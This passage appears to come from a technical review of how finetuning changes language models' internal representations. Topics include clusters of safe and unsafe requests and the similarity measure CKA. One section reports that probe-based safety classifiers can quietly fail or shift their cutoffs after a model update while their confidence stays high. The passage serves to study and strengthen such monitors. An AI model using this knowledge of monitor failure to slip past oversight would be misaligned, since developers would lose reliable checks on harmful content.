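Wu and Varshney (2025), in *Transformer-based Causal Language Models Perform Clustering*, grouped representations by the task each instruction sets. They first trained a six-layer transformer from scratch on 50 invented tasks, each with many differently worded instructions. The task clusters gradually became more distinct during training. Instructions that differed by a single task-changing word mostly ended up in different clusters, so the model wasn't just grouping similar wording.

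They then tested open language models on 16 real tasks, such as translating a word. They had ChatGPT write 50 phrasings of each task description and combined these with pairs of input and output words. They used k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a preset number of clusters, and compared the resulting clusters with three sets of labels. The only matched pair of models was GPT-J-6B and a version of it finetuned on instructions. The table gives the adjusted Rand index for both models.

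| Labels | GPT-J-6B | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Category (knowledge, linguistic or translation) | 0.697 | 0.749 |
| Original task description | 0.485 | 0.290 |
| Task description and word pair | 0.345 | 0.084 |

The tuned model matched the broad categories slightly better and the finer groups much worse. Using only one set of labels could therefore suggest that instruction tuning improved the clusters or that it nearly destroyed them, depending on how fine the labels were.

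We would expect this if finetuning shrinks differences within a category, but one pair of models is weak evidence. Wu and Varshney measured each model at the layer that best separated the categories. That layer may differ between the two models, so some of the loss could come from comparing different depths. They conclude only that task clusters appear with or without instruction tuning.

### Safe and unsafe requests

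Many studies of safety finetuning use only two groups, requests that a model should answer and requests it should refuse. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, scored each request by how much closer it lies to one group's centroid than to the other's:

$$\tau(x)=\lVert a(x)-\mu_U\rVert-\lVert a(x)-\mu_S\rVert$$

Here *a*(*x*) is the activation vector for request *x*, and $\mu_U$ and $\mu_S$ are the centroids of the unsafe and safe requests. The score is positive for a request closer to the safe centroid. The separation is the average score of the safe requests minus that of the unsafe ones.

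This is a raw distance, so it grows with the scale of the activations. It is 6.2 on the four points used to compare measures of separation. Doubling the gap raises it to 14.1, while halving the spread raises it to only 7.1, even though both changes give a separation ratio of 8.

Jain and colleagues built a synthetic language to control what makes a request unsafe. Each input combines an operation, which stands for a word like "design", with a string of symbols, which stands for its object, like "bike" or "bomb". The operation rearranges the vocabulary in a fixed way, and the model has to output the transformed string. The same operation can be safe with one kind of string and unsafe with another, so the model has to consider both. A small transformer first learned to follow these instructions. During safety finetuning, it then learned to answer every unsafe input with a special null symbol.

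One study compared supervised safety finetuning, which trains the model on the preferred response, with unlearning, which also makes the undesired response less likely, and with direct preference optimization. Safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, most clearly in the deeper layers. Unlearning and preference optimization separated the clusters more than supervised finetuning did, and preference optimization separated them more at a higher learning rate.

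The unsafe cluster also stretched into something like a line, while the safe cluster hardly changed shape. The direction with the most variance came to hold nearly 62% of the unsafe cluster's variance, compared with 12% for the safe cluster. At 62%, the effective dimension (the participation ratio) is at most 2.6, whereas at 12% it could be as high as 69. This differs from neural collapse, in which classes shrink toward a point. If the stretch is at right angles to the line between the centroids, it lowers the separation ratio without making the groups harder to tell apart.

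Changes in the weights help explain this asymmetry. Jain and colleagues examined how safety finetuning changed the weights in the last two layers. The change added output mostly in directions that the original weights could not reach, and this output was large for unsafe inputs but very small for safe ones. The representations of unsafe inputs therefore gained a new component, while those of safe inputs stayed roughly where they were.

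Jain and colleagues found similar clusters when they compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions, using 500 safe and unsafe instructions. This is weaker evidence about safety finetuning, because the chat versions had also learned to follow instructions and hold conversations. The activations are also averaged from the end of the request into the answer, so part of the separation may come from differences in wording between refusals and helpful replies.

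### Why training might separate the requests

In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a theoretical reason for the clusters. They prove that for KTO, one of the methods they consider for training a model on good and bad responses, the lowest possible loss is 1 − *D*, where *D* is the total variation distance between the distributions of good and bad responses. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. To reach the lowest loss, the model must therefore tell good responses from bad ones as well as possible.

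In safety data, a refusal is the good response only if the request is harmful, so the model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Haldar and colleagues argue that training on pairs of compliant answers and refusals should separate the two kinds of request more than training on ordinary preference data, where both responses to a harmless request comply and differ only in quality.

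The result about the loss concerns the probabilities of responses. Models with nearly identical outputs can have different representations, so experiments are needed to find out how early in the network the clusters form and how far apart they are. Haldar and colleagues report visible clusters with every method they tested. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) found greater separation in every aligned version of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than in the base model itself, which is a fairer comparison than one between unrelated models. The increase was smallest for a method that trained only on the model's own responses.

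Both studies measured separation with the Bhattacharyya distance. For two normally distributed clusters with the same covariance matrix Σ, this is

$$D_B=\tfrac18(\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2)$$

It compares the gap in each direction with the spread in that direction, so it does not grow just because all the activations do.

But safety finetuning doesn't always push groups apart. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) finetuned Qwen3-32B in several ways and compared safety-critical prompts with ordinary reasoning problems. It fitted a flat boundary between the two groups and measured how far each group's centroid was from that boundary.

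| Finetuning method | Change for safety prompts | Change for reasoning prompts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafR | +4.985 | −0.676 | +4.309 |
| SafB | +3.961 | −1.771 | +2.190 |
| SafeChain | +0.378 | −5.260 | −4.882 |

If the centroids are on opposite sides of the boundary, their two distances from it add up to the gap between them, measured perpendicular to the boundary. The last column gives this sum, calculated here from the other two columns. On that assumption, SafeChain brought the groups closer together, even though the safety prompts moved slightly farther from the boundary. The labels mostly separate kinds of task, so this result is only weak evidence about whether the model can tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

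How well the clusters separate depends on the token's position as well as the method. *Skin-Deep* (2026) found that harmful and harmless requests were well separated at the last token but only weakly at the first. This is expected because the first token's vector can't depend on the rest of the request. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. It found little separation just before the reasoning and much more just before the answer. By then the model had written different text for the two groups, which may account for some of the increase.

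### Safety classifiers after a model update

Developers sometimes train a small classifier on a model's hidden representations to flag harmful text. If they later finetune the model, the clusters for harmful and harmless text may remain just as distinct but move, so that the classifier's boundary no longer falls between them. In the two-cluster model, a mean shift reduced a fixed classifier's accuracy from 84% to 58% without changing the separation ratio.

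Sahoo and colleagues tested how far embeddings can move before such a classifier fails. They trained one on the embeddings (here, last-token vectors scaled to unit length) of online comments, half of them toxic. They measured AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Adding noise of size 0.028 to the embeddings lowered the AUC from 0.85–0.90 to 0.50, which is chance. Accuracy was then 51.7%, but the classifier's average confidence had fallen only from 0.85 to 0.73, so monitoring confidence alone would be a poor way to detect the failure.

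However, Sahoo and colleagues only simulated the model update, by adding random noise to the old embeddings. Their formula adds noise of size 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, for a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6. This turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees, rather than the roughly 1 degree they report.

The noise is also independent for each comment, so it blurs the clusters instead of just moving them. A classifier trained on the noisy embeddings would probably do worse too. Another simulation added the same vector to every embedding, which should shift all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave the AUC almost unchanged. But the study reports near-chance performance for every kind of drift, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the method.

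Sahoo and colleagues also claim that instruction tuning made toxic and harmless comments harder to separate. The base and tuned models had silhouette scores of 0.245 and 0.198, and Fisher ratios of 4.23 and 3.12, respectively. But the base model had 0.6 billion parameters and the tuned model had 4 billion, so the differences could come from size instead of tuning. Both measures were also taken before any drift was added, so they can't be used to tell whether the clusters remained afterward.

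Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, ran a more realistic test. He trained probes on four base models to distinguish unsafe from safe requests, then applied them unchanged to two real successors of each, a chat model and a distilled model finetuned on reasoning written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1. The requests came from XSTest, where safe prompts also contain alarming words, as in a question about killing a computer process.

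The angle in the table is how far finetuning rotated the line from the safe centroid to the unsafe one. "Old probe" means the base model's probe applied to the successor, and "new probe" means a probe trained on the successor.

| Base model (AUC of its probe) | Successor | Old probe, AUC | New probe, AUC | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
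| | Chat | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| | Chat | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| | Chat | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| | Chat | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

The old probes worked about as well on the successors as on the base models. New probes did slightly better on every successor than the original probe had on its base model, so finetuning made the requests a little easier to separate. This result is the opposite of Sahoo and colleagues' claim and comes from matched pairs of models, although the labels are different.

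For individual prompts, the cosine similarity between the activations of a base model and its distilled successor was 0.79 to 0.96. This corresponds to a rotation of 16 to 38 degrees, comparable to the simulated rotation of 31 degrees. The probes probably kept working because a real update moves the activations of similar inputs in similar ways, while independent noise scatters them. A probe also responds only to movement along its own weight vector, so much of a rotation can leave its scores unchanged.

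Tsatsos built 38 comparison directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated these about as much as it rotated the safety direction. A large angle is therefore not evidence that finetuning targeted the distinction between safe and unsafe requests.

The probes' cutoffs were less robust. On a second set of prompts, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these requests, even though the AUC on this set changed by at most 0.042. The scores had stayed in much the same order but had apparently risen. Anyone reusing a probe should at least recalibrate its cutoff on labeled examples from the new model.

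This second set also makes it less clear what the "safe" and "unsafe" clusters represent. On XSTest, the probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier that used only the text's characters. On the second set, the advantage was only 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B and no more than 0.20 for any model. Some of the separation may reflect how dangerous a request sounds, so studies of safety clusters should compare their results with a text-only classifier.

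Finetuning can also change a model's answers when the groups were already easy to separate. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their finetuned versions on judging whether statements, including negated ones, were true. Probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several of the base models didn't use this information in their answers. Finetuning fixed the answers, but this improvement would not have shown up in a measurement of the separation between true and false statements.

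## Experiments that change the geometry directly

Ordinary finetuning changes a model's geometry and its behavior together, so a study that only measures them can't show whether one caused the other. Two 2026 studies trained language models to have a particular geometry without training them to give correct answers, then checked whether the answers improved. A third 2026 study compared the layers that finetuning changed most with those that mattered most for the output.

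### Training for parallel directions

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) used a guessing game adapted from neuroscience. Each trial presents one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "teq", and the model chooses left or right. A correct choice earns $25 or $5, and a wrong one earns nothing. Every 15 to 32 trials, the correct choice switches sides for all four words without warning. The prompt contains the full history of earlier trials.

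After a reversal, a model that has learned the two rules can switch all four answers after one mistake, while a model that learns word by word has to relearn each answer separately. The first appearance of a second word after the reversal therefore distinguishes the two. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if accuracy on these trials was significantly above 50%. Because a session has only about 9 to 15 reversals, passing requires roughly 80% to 90% accuracy, and a moderate gain in accuracy can greatly increase the share of sessions that pass.

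To define the geometric loss, they sorted the hidden representations by the rule in force, the correct response and the reward. Each label has two values, which gives eight clusters. Four pairs of clusters differ only in the rule, and each pair has a vector that runs from one centroid to the other. The loss penalizes any angle between these four vectors, and does the same for the response and the reward:

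$$\mathcal L=\sum_f\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(d_i^f,d_j^f)\bigr)$$

Here *f* is one of the three labels and $d_1^f,\dots,d_4^f$ are its four vectors. The loss is 0 when the vectors for each label all point the same way, like the parallel edges of a box. Zeng and Wang trained LoRA adapters on this loss instead of the usual next-token prediction loss. For comparison, they also finetuned models in the ordinary way to predict the responses and rewards.

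| Model | Sessions with inference | Accuracy on the first inference trial |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.2% | 45% |
| Geometric loss only | 43.2% | 63% |
| Ordinary finetuning | 76.1% | 77% |

The geometric loss raised accuracy a little over half as much as ordinary finetuning did. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when the loss applied to the middle third of the layers and by 21 points when it applied to the last third. For the first third, the rise was 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

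However, the loss nearly gives the model the answers. Suppose that "baf" and "teq" earn the same reward, and that under the first rule the correct response is "left" for "baf" and "right" for "teq". The response vector then runs from "baf" to "teq" under the first rule, and from "teq" to "baf" under the second, where the answers swap. The two vectors can be parallel only if a word's position along their shared direction depends on which response is currently correct, which is what the model has to work out. The only part of the answer the loss doesn't supply is which end of the direction should lead to the word "left".

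The method uses the correct response for every training trial, although Zeng and Wang present it as needing no additional annotations. They report no run with shuffled labels. The comparison by depth does not rule out the labels as the source of the gain, because early layers may be unable to combine the current word with the history of the game. A better control would train with an ordinary classifier loss on the same labels at the same layers. If that worked equally well, the parallel arrangement would not be the reason for the gain.

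The loss also depends little on cluster separation, because vector length doesn't affect cosines. In the four-point example with one cluster at (0, 0) and (0, 2) and the other at (4, 0) and (4, 2), the two vectors from the first cluster to the second are parallel. They would still be parallel if the second cluster moved to (0.04, 0) and (0.04, 2), although the separation ratio would fall from 4 to 0.04.

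### Training toward circles and helices

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used labels that reveal less about the answer. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with offsets of up to 95 months. The base model was always right when the starting month's number plus the offset was 12 or less, but its overall accuracy was only 36.3%.

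Earlier research had found that this model represents numbers partly as positions on circles. On a circle with a period of 10, for example, 3 and 13 have the same position, which records the last digit. Todd and colleagues used probes trained on plain addition problems to find such circles for the starting month and the offset, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. Their loss moves the centroids toward evenly spaced positions on each circle:

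$$\mathcal L=\frac1K\sum_v\frac{\lVert\mu_v-\mu_v^{*}\rVert^2}{r_0^2}+\lambda\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0}-\tau\right)^2$$

Here $\mu_v$ is the centroid of all prompts with the value *v*, $\mu_v^{*}$ is its target position and *K* is the number of values. The constant $r_0$ is the root mean square distance of the base model's centroids from their mean. The second term, with weight λ, pushes the within-cluster spread σ toward τ times the base model's spread $\sigma_0$. The loss uses the starting month and the offset, which are both in the question, but never the month that answers it.

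Todd and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter on layer 4 and computed the loss at layer 18, using only the 210 questions with sums of 24 or less. Accuracy on all 1,074 questions rose to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% for the best adapter trained on the correct answers. Both figures are the best results from many settings. When they instead chose the settings by accuracy on sums from 25 to 36, both methods reached 62.8%.

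The other task was to predict line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width, which requires a model to track how many characters have passed since the last break. Llama-3.1-8B represents this count roughly as a helix, a circle that also rises steadily along a third direction. Training toward an ideal helix at layer 5 reduced the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while ordinary finetuning reduced it to 4.6. The geometric adapter also slightly lowered scores on unrelated tests, such as MMLU (from 65.4% to 62.5%), which the month adapter had not done.

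The control runs help separate the effect of the shape from that of the labels.

| Training | Months, accuracy | Line breaks, error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 36.3% | 13.5 |
| Ideal circles or helix | 73.3% | 7.3 |
| Base model's own centroids, moved farther apart | 61.9% | 9.0 |
| Values evenly spaced along a line | 60.5% | 8.4 |
| Linear probe must output the value | 45.9% | 7.9 |
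| Ideal shape in random directions | 28.4% | 10.6 |

Spacing the values along a line, which uses the same labels as the circles, produced about two thirds of the gain on months. On line breaks, training a linear probe to output the count produced 90% of the gain. So the ideal shape helped, but much of the improvement came from making the model represent the right quantities at all. The random directions made the month task worse but still produced almost half of the gain on line breaks, so part of that gain didn't depend on choosing the right directions.

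Assigning the values to the wrong positions on the circles reduced accuracy on months to 10.2%. This rules out that training on these prompts helps regardless of the targets. It doesn't separate the effect of the shape from that of the label information, because the shuffled targets make both wrong.

### Better separation with worse answers

These experiments also tested cluster separation more directly than Zeng and Wang's did, because the loss sets targets for both the distance between centroids and the spread within clusters. In the best setting for months, the targets were 1.45 times the base model's distances and 1.25 times its spread. Meeting both would raise the separation ratio in the supervised directions by only about 16%. For line breaks, the targets were 1.2 times the distances and 0.5 times the spread, which would more than double the ratio.

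In one variant, Todd and colleagues pulled every prompt toward its target position, instead of only the centroids. The prompts' average squared distance from a target equals their centroid's squared distance from it plus their variance around the centroid, so this loss also falls as each cluster shrinks toward a point. Without the term that controls the spread, the clusters collapsed in the supervised directions. Accuracy was 45.0% overall and 65.4% on the range of sums used in training, where the base model had scored 79.0%.

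Restoring the spread term raised overall accuracy to almost 70%. Pushing these clusters toward perfect separation made the model worse even on questions it had trained on. Collapse may have erased differences the model needed, since prompts with the same offset still have different starting months.

### Patching the sharper geometry into the base model

Training toward a geometry also changes activations that the loss doesn't mention. To find out whether the supervised geometry accounts for the gain, Todd and colleagues used activation patching, which transfers part of one model's activations to another:

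1. Run the finetuned model on a prompt and save the activation vector at a chosen layer.
2. Run the base model on the same prompt up to that layer.
3. Replace the part of the base model's vector that lies in the chosen directions with the corresponding part of the saved vector.
4. Let the base model's remaining layers finish the computation, and check the answer.

If *P* projects onto the chosen directions, the patched vector is $Ph_{\text{finetuned}}+(I-P)h_{\text{base}}$. If the answers improve as much as they did after finetuning, the patched part is enough to explain the gain.

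Patching the month and offset circles raised the base model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%, no better than patching random directions. For line breaks, patching the helix reduced the error from 13.5 to 12.9 characters. In both tasks, the result was the same whether the activations came from the geometric adapter or the ordinary one.

The month adapters changed a single early layer, and the line-break adapters changed only layers 0 to 5, so every weight after the patched layer was identical in the base and finetuned models. The later layers behaved differently only because they received different activations. The explanation therefore can't be that finetuning had also adapted the later layers to use the sharper geometry in a way the base model's couldn't.

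The missing part of the gain came from other directions in the same layers. On the month problems, patching the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most raised accuracy to 68.9%, and patching 64 raised it to 73.0%. These directions mostly carried the sum of the starting month and the offset. When Todd and colleagues replaced each prompt's values in the 16 directions with the average for all prompts with the same sum, accuracy was still 60.5%. When they used the average for all prompts with the same offset instead, it was only 22.2%.

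The loss sharpened the model's representations of the two numbers, and the model then computed a clearer sum from them, even though the sum was not part of the loss. Patching the circles at layer 18 may come too late, after the model has already computed the sum.

In the line-break task, removing the three supervised directions from the base model hardly affected its errors at the line widths used in training. Removing the three directions in which the count centroids varied most raised the error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters. The base model apparently relied little on the directions that the probes had found, which helps explain why sharpening the values there failed. The change was also spread across more dimensions than in the month task, since patching 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions at layer 5 recovered only 68% of the gain.

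A failed patch would be harder to interpret in a fully finetuned model, because the later weights change too. The patch might have missed part of the relevant activations, or the gain might depend on changes to the later weights. Patching the complete activation vectors at every token would distinguish these explanations. If that didn't recover the full gain, changes to the later weights would have to account for the rest.

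### What ordinary finetuning did to the same geometry

Imposing a geometry can improve behavior in these tasks, but the line-break results suggest that ordinary finetuning doesn't work by producing the same geometry. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit to the ideal helix, the base model scored 0.69, the ordinary adapter 0.73 and the geometric adapter 0.93. Yet the ordinary adapter made the smallest errors, and patching its helix into the base model recovered only about 7% of that adapter's improvement.

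The month results are less clear. Ordinary finetuning sharpened the circles for the sum, raising their fit to the ideal shape by an average of 0.23. But the patching test covered only the circles for the starting month and the offset, so it can't show how much the sharper sum circles contributed.

Neither experiment tests whether a change in CKA or in a whole layer's separation ratio improves behavior. The month loss supervised only 14 of 4,096 dimensions, perhaps too few to change either measure much.

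### Where layers change and where they matter

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li and colleagues asked whether the layers that finetuning changes most are also the ones the finetuned model depends on most. They fully finetuned GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B for sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation, with two datasets per task.

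They measured importance with edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection through which the output of one component feeds into a later one. The components are mainly attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feedforward blocks, which process each token separately. For each input *x*, the researchers made a corrupted version *x*′ that hid the information the task required, such as the words expressing sentiment. The score of the edge from component *u* to component *v* is

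$$S_{u\to v}=\bigl|\,\mathbb E_x\,\langle\nabla_{a_v}M(x),\;a_v(x)-a_v(x')\rangle\,\bigr|$$

where $a_v(x)-a_v(x')$ is the change that corrupting *u* causes in the input to *v*. The metric *M* is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the best wrong one, and the gradient describes how sensitive *M* is to the input of *v*. The product estimates how much *M* would change if that edge carried the corrupted signal, without a separate run for every edge.

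Because this is only an approximation, Li and colleagues also actually patched the 400 highest-scoring edges. This reduced performance by 79% to 86%, while patching 400 random edges reduced it by 44% to 67%. The ranking is therefore informative, although patching random edges also did considerable damage.

They measured change by comparing attention patterns before and after finetuning. They also applied the model's output head, which normally turns the last layer's vector into token scores, to every earlier layer and checked how well it recovered the correct answer. Recovery improved mostly in the later layers. This method can miss an answer that an early layer holds in a form the output head can't decode. But a more direct measure of each layer's geometry also showed the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of the layers.

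The importance scores were concentrated in fewer layers than the changes in attention. Li and colleagues measure the spread with an entropy that is 1 when the scores are spread evenly over all layers and 0 when they all fall in one. For importance, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.74, which in a 32-layer model would correspond to an even spread over about 4 to 13 layers. The layers whose attention changed most were often not the most important ones, and Li and colleagues describe the relation between internal change and importance as weak.

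A high importance score, like a low CKA, doesn't show which of finetuning's changes mattered. The scores describe what the finetuned model uses, including components that the base model already used and that finetuning didn't change. Patching the differences between the two models, as Todd and colleagues did, or swapping weights back, as Liu and colleagues did, comes closer to finding which changes improved the behavior.

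Li and colleagues intervened to reduce one consequence of finetuning, the damage it can do to other tasks. Training BERT on parts of speech had moved its preposition labels closer together. In the language models, training on one task generally lowered performance on dissimilar ones, and the loss tended to be larger when the tasks shared more of their important edges. When the researchers froze the shared components and finetuned the rest, the model kept some of the performance it would otherwise have lost.

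## How to combine the measures in one study

One set of recorded activations is enough to compute both the separation ratio and CKA, so most of the work in using them together is in the extra finetuning runs that serve as controls. The steps below are for a language model finetuned to classify text. The same steps apply to an image study, except that there is no token position to choose.

### Decisions to make in advance

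The researcher should ask a yes-or-no question that the measurements could settle either way, such as whether finetuning on film reviews moved favorable and unfavorable reviews farther apart, relative to their spread. "What did finetuning do to layer 20?" is too open. The question determines the labels, and the researcher should choose them before looking at any activations, because a long enough search will find some grouping that finetuning happened to separate. The researcher should also choose a second set of labels at this stage, unrelated to the task, such as long and short reviews.

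Both models need to process the same inputs, and neither should have trained on them. A finetuning study should use one set of inputs from the finetuning task and another set of ordinary inputs, and report the results separately, because similarity can depend on the dataset. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 image models on 23 datasets and found that two models could be similar on one dataset and dissimilar on another. For example, some models trained on labeled images were similar to each other on photographs of pets but not on ImageNet.

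Finally, the researcher chooses the layer and the token position. If they don't know which layer to expect a change in, they can use half of the inputs to find one and report the measurements for that layer on the other half.

### The measurements

1. Run the inputs through both models and save the vectors. With 2,000 texts, 32 layers and 4,096 neurons, this takes about 1 GB per model.
2. In each model, compute the distance between centroids, the within-cluster spread and their ratio, correcting the distance for small-sample bias. The two raw values show whether the clusters moved apart or tightened. This step needs labels but very little computation.
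3. Compute debiased CKA between the two models. It needs no labels and can detect changes that the chosen labels miss.
4. Subtract the base model's mean vector from the finetuned model's and record the length of the difference. This is the mean shift, which affects neither the ratio nor CKA. It costs almost nothing.
5. Compute each model's effective dimension, to see whether the variance has become concentrated in fewer directions. The participation ratio needs only the total variance and a sum that CKA already uses.
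6. Train a linear probe on each model, then apply the base model's probe to the finetuned model without retraining it. The new probe tests whether the labels have become easier to read, and the old one tests whether the old boundary still works. Probes need their own training inputs. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* set aside 20% of these to choose the probe's settings, and averaged the accuracy over three random seeds.
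7. Test both models' behavior on the same inputs and save every answer, since two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree on many inputs. This is the slowest step if the models write long answers.

### How many inputs CKA needs

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* tested how much CKA scores between image models change with the number of images. It used subsets of ImageNet with 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 images from each of 1,000 classes. Linear CKA stabilized at 10 images per class (10,000 in total), while a version of CKA that responds mainly to close neighbors needed 30 per class (30,000 in total). Linear CKA also remained stable for every pair among six models across 500 random subsets of 10,000 images.

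A study with two labels may need fewer inputs than one with 1,000 classes. Ordinary CKA tends to fall as inputs are added, so a debiased score may stabilize with fewer inputs. One way to check whether there are enough inputs is to compute the score on half of them and then on all of them. If the two scores differ by more than the effect of interest, the study needs more inputs.

The table of pairwise similarities grows with the square of the number of inputs, so 10,000 inputs give 100 million entries. Linear CKA can be computed without this table by using the matrix $Y^{\top}X$, whose size doesn't depend on the number of inputs. The debiasing terms can be computed from just each vector's length and its dot product with the sum of all the vectors.

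Recording only some of a layer's neurons is a riskier way to save memory. In *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) found that when both the inputs and the neurons are small samples, the usual debiased CKA can come arbitrarily close to 0 even for perfectly aligned representations. They offer a corrected version, but a finetuning study can avoid the problem by recording the whole layer.

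*Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) recommends sampling about as many inputs as neurons. It studies a distance closely related to CKA. The error in estimating this distance falls in proportion to 1/inputs + 1/neurons, so adding only inputs or only neurons eventually stops helping. The advice applies to studies that record only a sample of the neurons, such as brain recordings. When a study records the whole layer, only the inputs are a sample, and adding more of them continues to reduce the error.

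### Uncertainty from the choice of inputs

Resampling the inputs shows how much the results depend on the choice of inputs. The usual method, the bootstrap, draws *n* inputs with replacement, so some appear more than once. Repeated inputs are a problem for CKA because the copies match each other perfectly in both models. A resample contains on average *n* − 1 off-diagonal entries that compare an input with itself, almost as many as the *n* diagonal entries that debiasing removes.

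*Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) solves the same problem for patterns of brain activity by leaving out these comparisons. A simpler option is to draw a few hundred random halves of the inputs without replacement. The standard deviation of the scores across the halves approximates the standard error for the full set, because using half as many inputs doubles the variance of an average, but drawing them without replacement from a fixed set halves it again.

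Each half should contain the same inputs for both models. If the inputs come in groups, such as several reviews of one film, each group should stay together. Xiong and colleagues warn that the bootstrap is unreliable for their distance when the true value is at or near zero. Error bars may therefore also be unreliable for a layer that has barely changed, with a CKA very close to 1.

### Control runs

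A second finetuning run with a different seed shows which changes are reproducible. Because CKA is the cosine of the angle between two similarity tables, each run's CKA with the base model can be used to calculate a baseline for comparing the runs. Suppose each run has a CKA of 0.9 with the base model. If the parts of their tables that the base model doesn't account for are unrelated, the CKA between the two runs is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A higher score means the runs changed the arrangement in partly the same way.

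The baseline should come from the study's own data. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained networks from scratch on independent noisy samples of the same task and measured how well an input's nearest neighbor in one network predicted its neighbors in another. In a two-layer linear network with more training examples than input dimensions, the correlation between what two networks learn is

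$$\rho=\frac{\mathrm{SNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+\frac{1}{\alpha-1}}$$

where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio and α is the number of training examples per input dimension. With an SNR of 10, the correlation is 0.95 for α = 3 but only 0.5 for α = 1.1. These aren't finetuned models or CKA scores, but the result is a good reason not to borrow a threshold for "similar" from a study with different data. Umar and Laio also found that stronger alignment doesn't necessarily mean better generalization, so agreement between two seeds is not evidence that either model is good.

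Another useful control is to finetune on the same inputs with shuffled labels, for the same number of steps. Any change that also appears in this run doesn't depend on the correct labels. But a network may have to memorize shuffled labels one by one, which could change it in ways that ordinary finetuning wouldn't. Each of these control runs takes about as much compute as the original finetuning.

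The other controls reuse the saved activations. If the separation ratio also rises for the unrelated labels, the change is not specific to the task. Shuffling the labels at measurement time shows how much separation appears by chance. With 1,000 inputs per label and no correction for bias, the ratio for shuffled labels should be about 0.045.

The corresponding control for CKA is to shuffle how inputs are paired between the two models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, do this 200 times and check whether the real score exceeds the shuffled ones. This tests whether two representations are related at all. A finetuned model is almost always related to its base model, so passing the test means little, and the comparison between seeds is more informative.

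### One layer with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher finetunes a model on film reviews and measures layer 20's representations of 1,000 favorable and 1,000 unfavorable held-out reviews. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Measurement | Base model | Finetuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between centroids | 12 | 26 |
| Within-cluster spread | 40 | 40 |
| Separation ratio, favorable and unfavorable | 0.30 | 0.65 |
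| Separation ratio, long and short | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Effective dimension | 20 | 18.5 |
| Accuracy of a new probe | 86% | 99% |
| Accuracy of the base model's probe | 86% | 91% |
| Accuracy of the model's own answers | 84% | 97% |

CKA between the base and finetuned models is 0.93, and the mean shift is 20. Finetuning with a second seed gives a ratio of 0.64 and the same CKA of 0.93 with the base model. The two finetuned models have a CKA of 0.99 with each other. Finetuning on shuffled labels gives a ratio of 0.31 and a CKA of 0.98 with the base model.

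The ratio more than doubled because the centroids moved apart while the spread stayed the same. If the two runs had changed the representations in unrelated ways, the CKA between the runs would have been about 0.93² = 0.86. It was 0.99, so most of the change is reproducible. Finetuning on shuffled labels left the ratio almost unchanged, so the separation depends on the correct labels. The ratio for length fell slightly for the same reason as in the toy example of four reviews.

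The researcher can also check whether the wider gap explains the drop in CKA. Suppose the variance within each cluster is 30 along the line between the centroids. Each centroid is 6 from the midpoint before finetuning and 13 after, so the total variance along the line rises from 6² + 30 = 66 to 13² + 30 = 199. The base model's total variance is 40² + 6² = 1,636. Squaring this and dividing by the effective dimension of 20 gives about 133,800, the sum of the squared variances over all directions. All but 66² of this sum, or about 129,400, comes from the other directions. If these did not change and are uncorrelated with the line between the centroids, CKA should be

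$$\frac{129{,}400+(6\cdot 13+30)^2}{\sqrt{(129{,}400+66^2)(129{,}400+199^2)}}\approx 0.94$$

The measured score is 0.93, so the wider gap accounts for most of the drop.

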